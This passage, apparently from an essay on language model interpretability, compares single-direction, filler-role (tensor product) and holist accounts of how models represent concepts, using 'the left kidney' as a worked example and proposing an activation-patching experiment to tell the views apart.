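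Grindrod concludes that it is not currently plausible that word meanings are composed of SAE features, and that the holistic picture can accommodate these features if they are countable. There is always another direction between any two, so if every direction were a meaningful feature, there would be infinitely many features, and they would be hard to arrange as a network of separate items. Grindrod thinks it unlikely that every direction is meaningful, since one would not expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning".

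The days of the week are a harder case, because points between Monday and Tuesday seem to have a meaning. Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as that of "tall", may be continuous. One could also count the whole circle of days as a single item.

This holism gives little support to the argument from many causes, because it concerns similarities in meaning, while the arrows in an attribution graph represent causal contributions. The pregnancy feature contributes to the preeclampsia feature even though their meanings are quite different, and two features with similar meanings need not contribute to each other. Grindrod's paper also describes how language models capture meaning, without claiming that language itself must work that way.

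### Fillers bound to roles

A sum of concepts can't show how the concepts belong together. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models combine each piece of content, or filler, with a position in a structure, or role:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. W and b map the result to the model's activation h.

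In the sentence "The left kidney and the right lung are enlarged", we can treat the sides as fillers, with left as (1, 0) and right as (0, 1), and the organs as roles, with kidney as (1, 0) and lung as (0, 1).

| Sentence | Sum of the separate concepts | Left kidney, left lung, right kidney, right lung |
|---|---|---|
| Left kidney and right lung | Left + right + kidney + lung | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Right kidney and left lung | Left + right + kidney + lung | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

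The sum of concepts is the same for both sentences, which is the binding problem that Hinton and colleagues described. The products differ, and one can recover the kidney's side from only the two numbers that involve the kidney.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to activations for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as roles. It explained more than 90% of the variance in three embedding models and more than 60% in three language models.

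They also tested whether the structure affects behaviour. The language models had to complete a passive version of the sentence, and the researchers replaced activations to make the models name a different subject. Replacements calculated from the formula had almost the same effects as activations from a real second prompt, with correlations of at least 0.9998. The correlations cover every layer and token, including many where neither replacement probably has much effect, so they may overstate the agreement where the effects are larger. The researchers also specified the roles by hand, and all their sentences had the same simple structure.

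The filler-role account extends the single-direction view. Each pair, such as left with kidney, still adds a fixed vector, but the vectors for different pairs share components, so the formula can predict combinations it has not been fitted to. It generalised to such combinations in an exploratory test.

### What each view predicts for "the left kidney"

None of these works tested anatomical phrases, but the views make different predictions about them.

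If concepts are single directions, "left" and "kidney" each add their own vector to the representation. Adding the difference between "right" and "left", measured in sentences about hands or lungs, should then also change a left kidney to a right one. If the model instead represents organs as roles and sides as their fillers, a difference measured for lungs should change only the lung's side.

One dimension is enough to represent two sides, so a multidimensional view adds little to the explanation of "left". It leads to distinct predictions if the model arranges locations around the trunk in a circle, from front to left to back to right. A phrase for a place between the left kidney and the spine should then have an intermediate angle, and rotating the activation should move the answer through neighbouring structures. If left–right and front–back instead vary independently, they would count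 as two one-dimensional features under Engels and colleagues' definition.

For a holist, the meaning of "left kidney" depends most on neighbouring concepts such as "right kidney", "left ureter" and "spleen". Training a model on medicine could change these neighbours while its "left kidney" feature stays active on exactly the same texts. A holist would then say the meaning has changed, but on the single-direction view the concept is the same if its direction has not moved.

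The single-direction and filler-role predictions are the easiest to compare. A researcher could measure how activations change from "left" to "right" in sentences about lungs, then add that difference at the full stop after "The left lung and the left kidney are enlarged". The full stop is better than the word "kidney" because a transformer can keep the two sides apart by storing each at its own organ's token. The model would then name the side of each organ, with attention to the earlier words blocked so that it can't retrieve the original sides from them. If both sides change, the model has a general direction for "left". If only the lung's side changes, it has bound each side to its organ.
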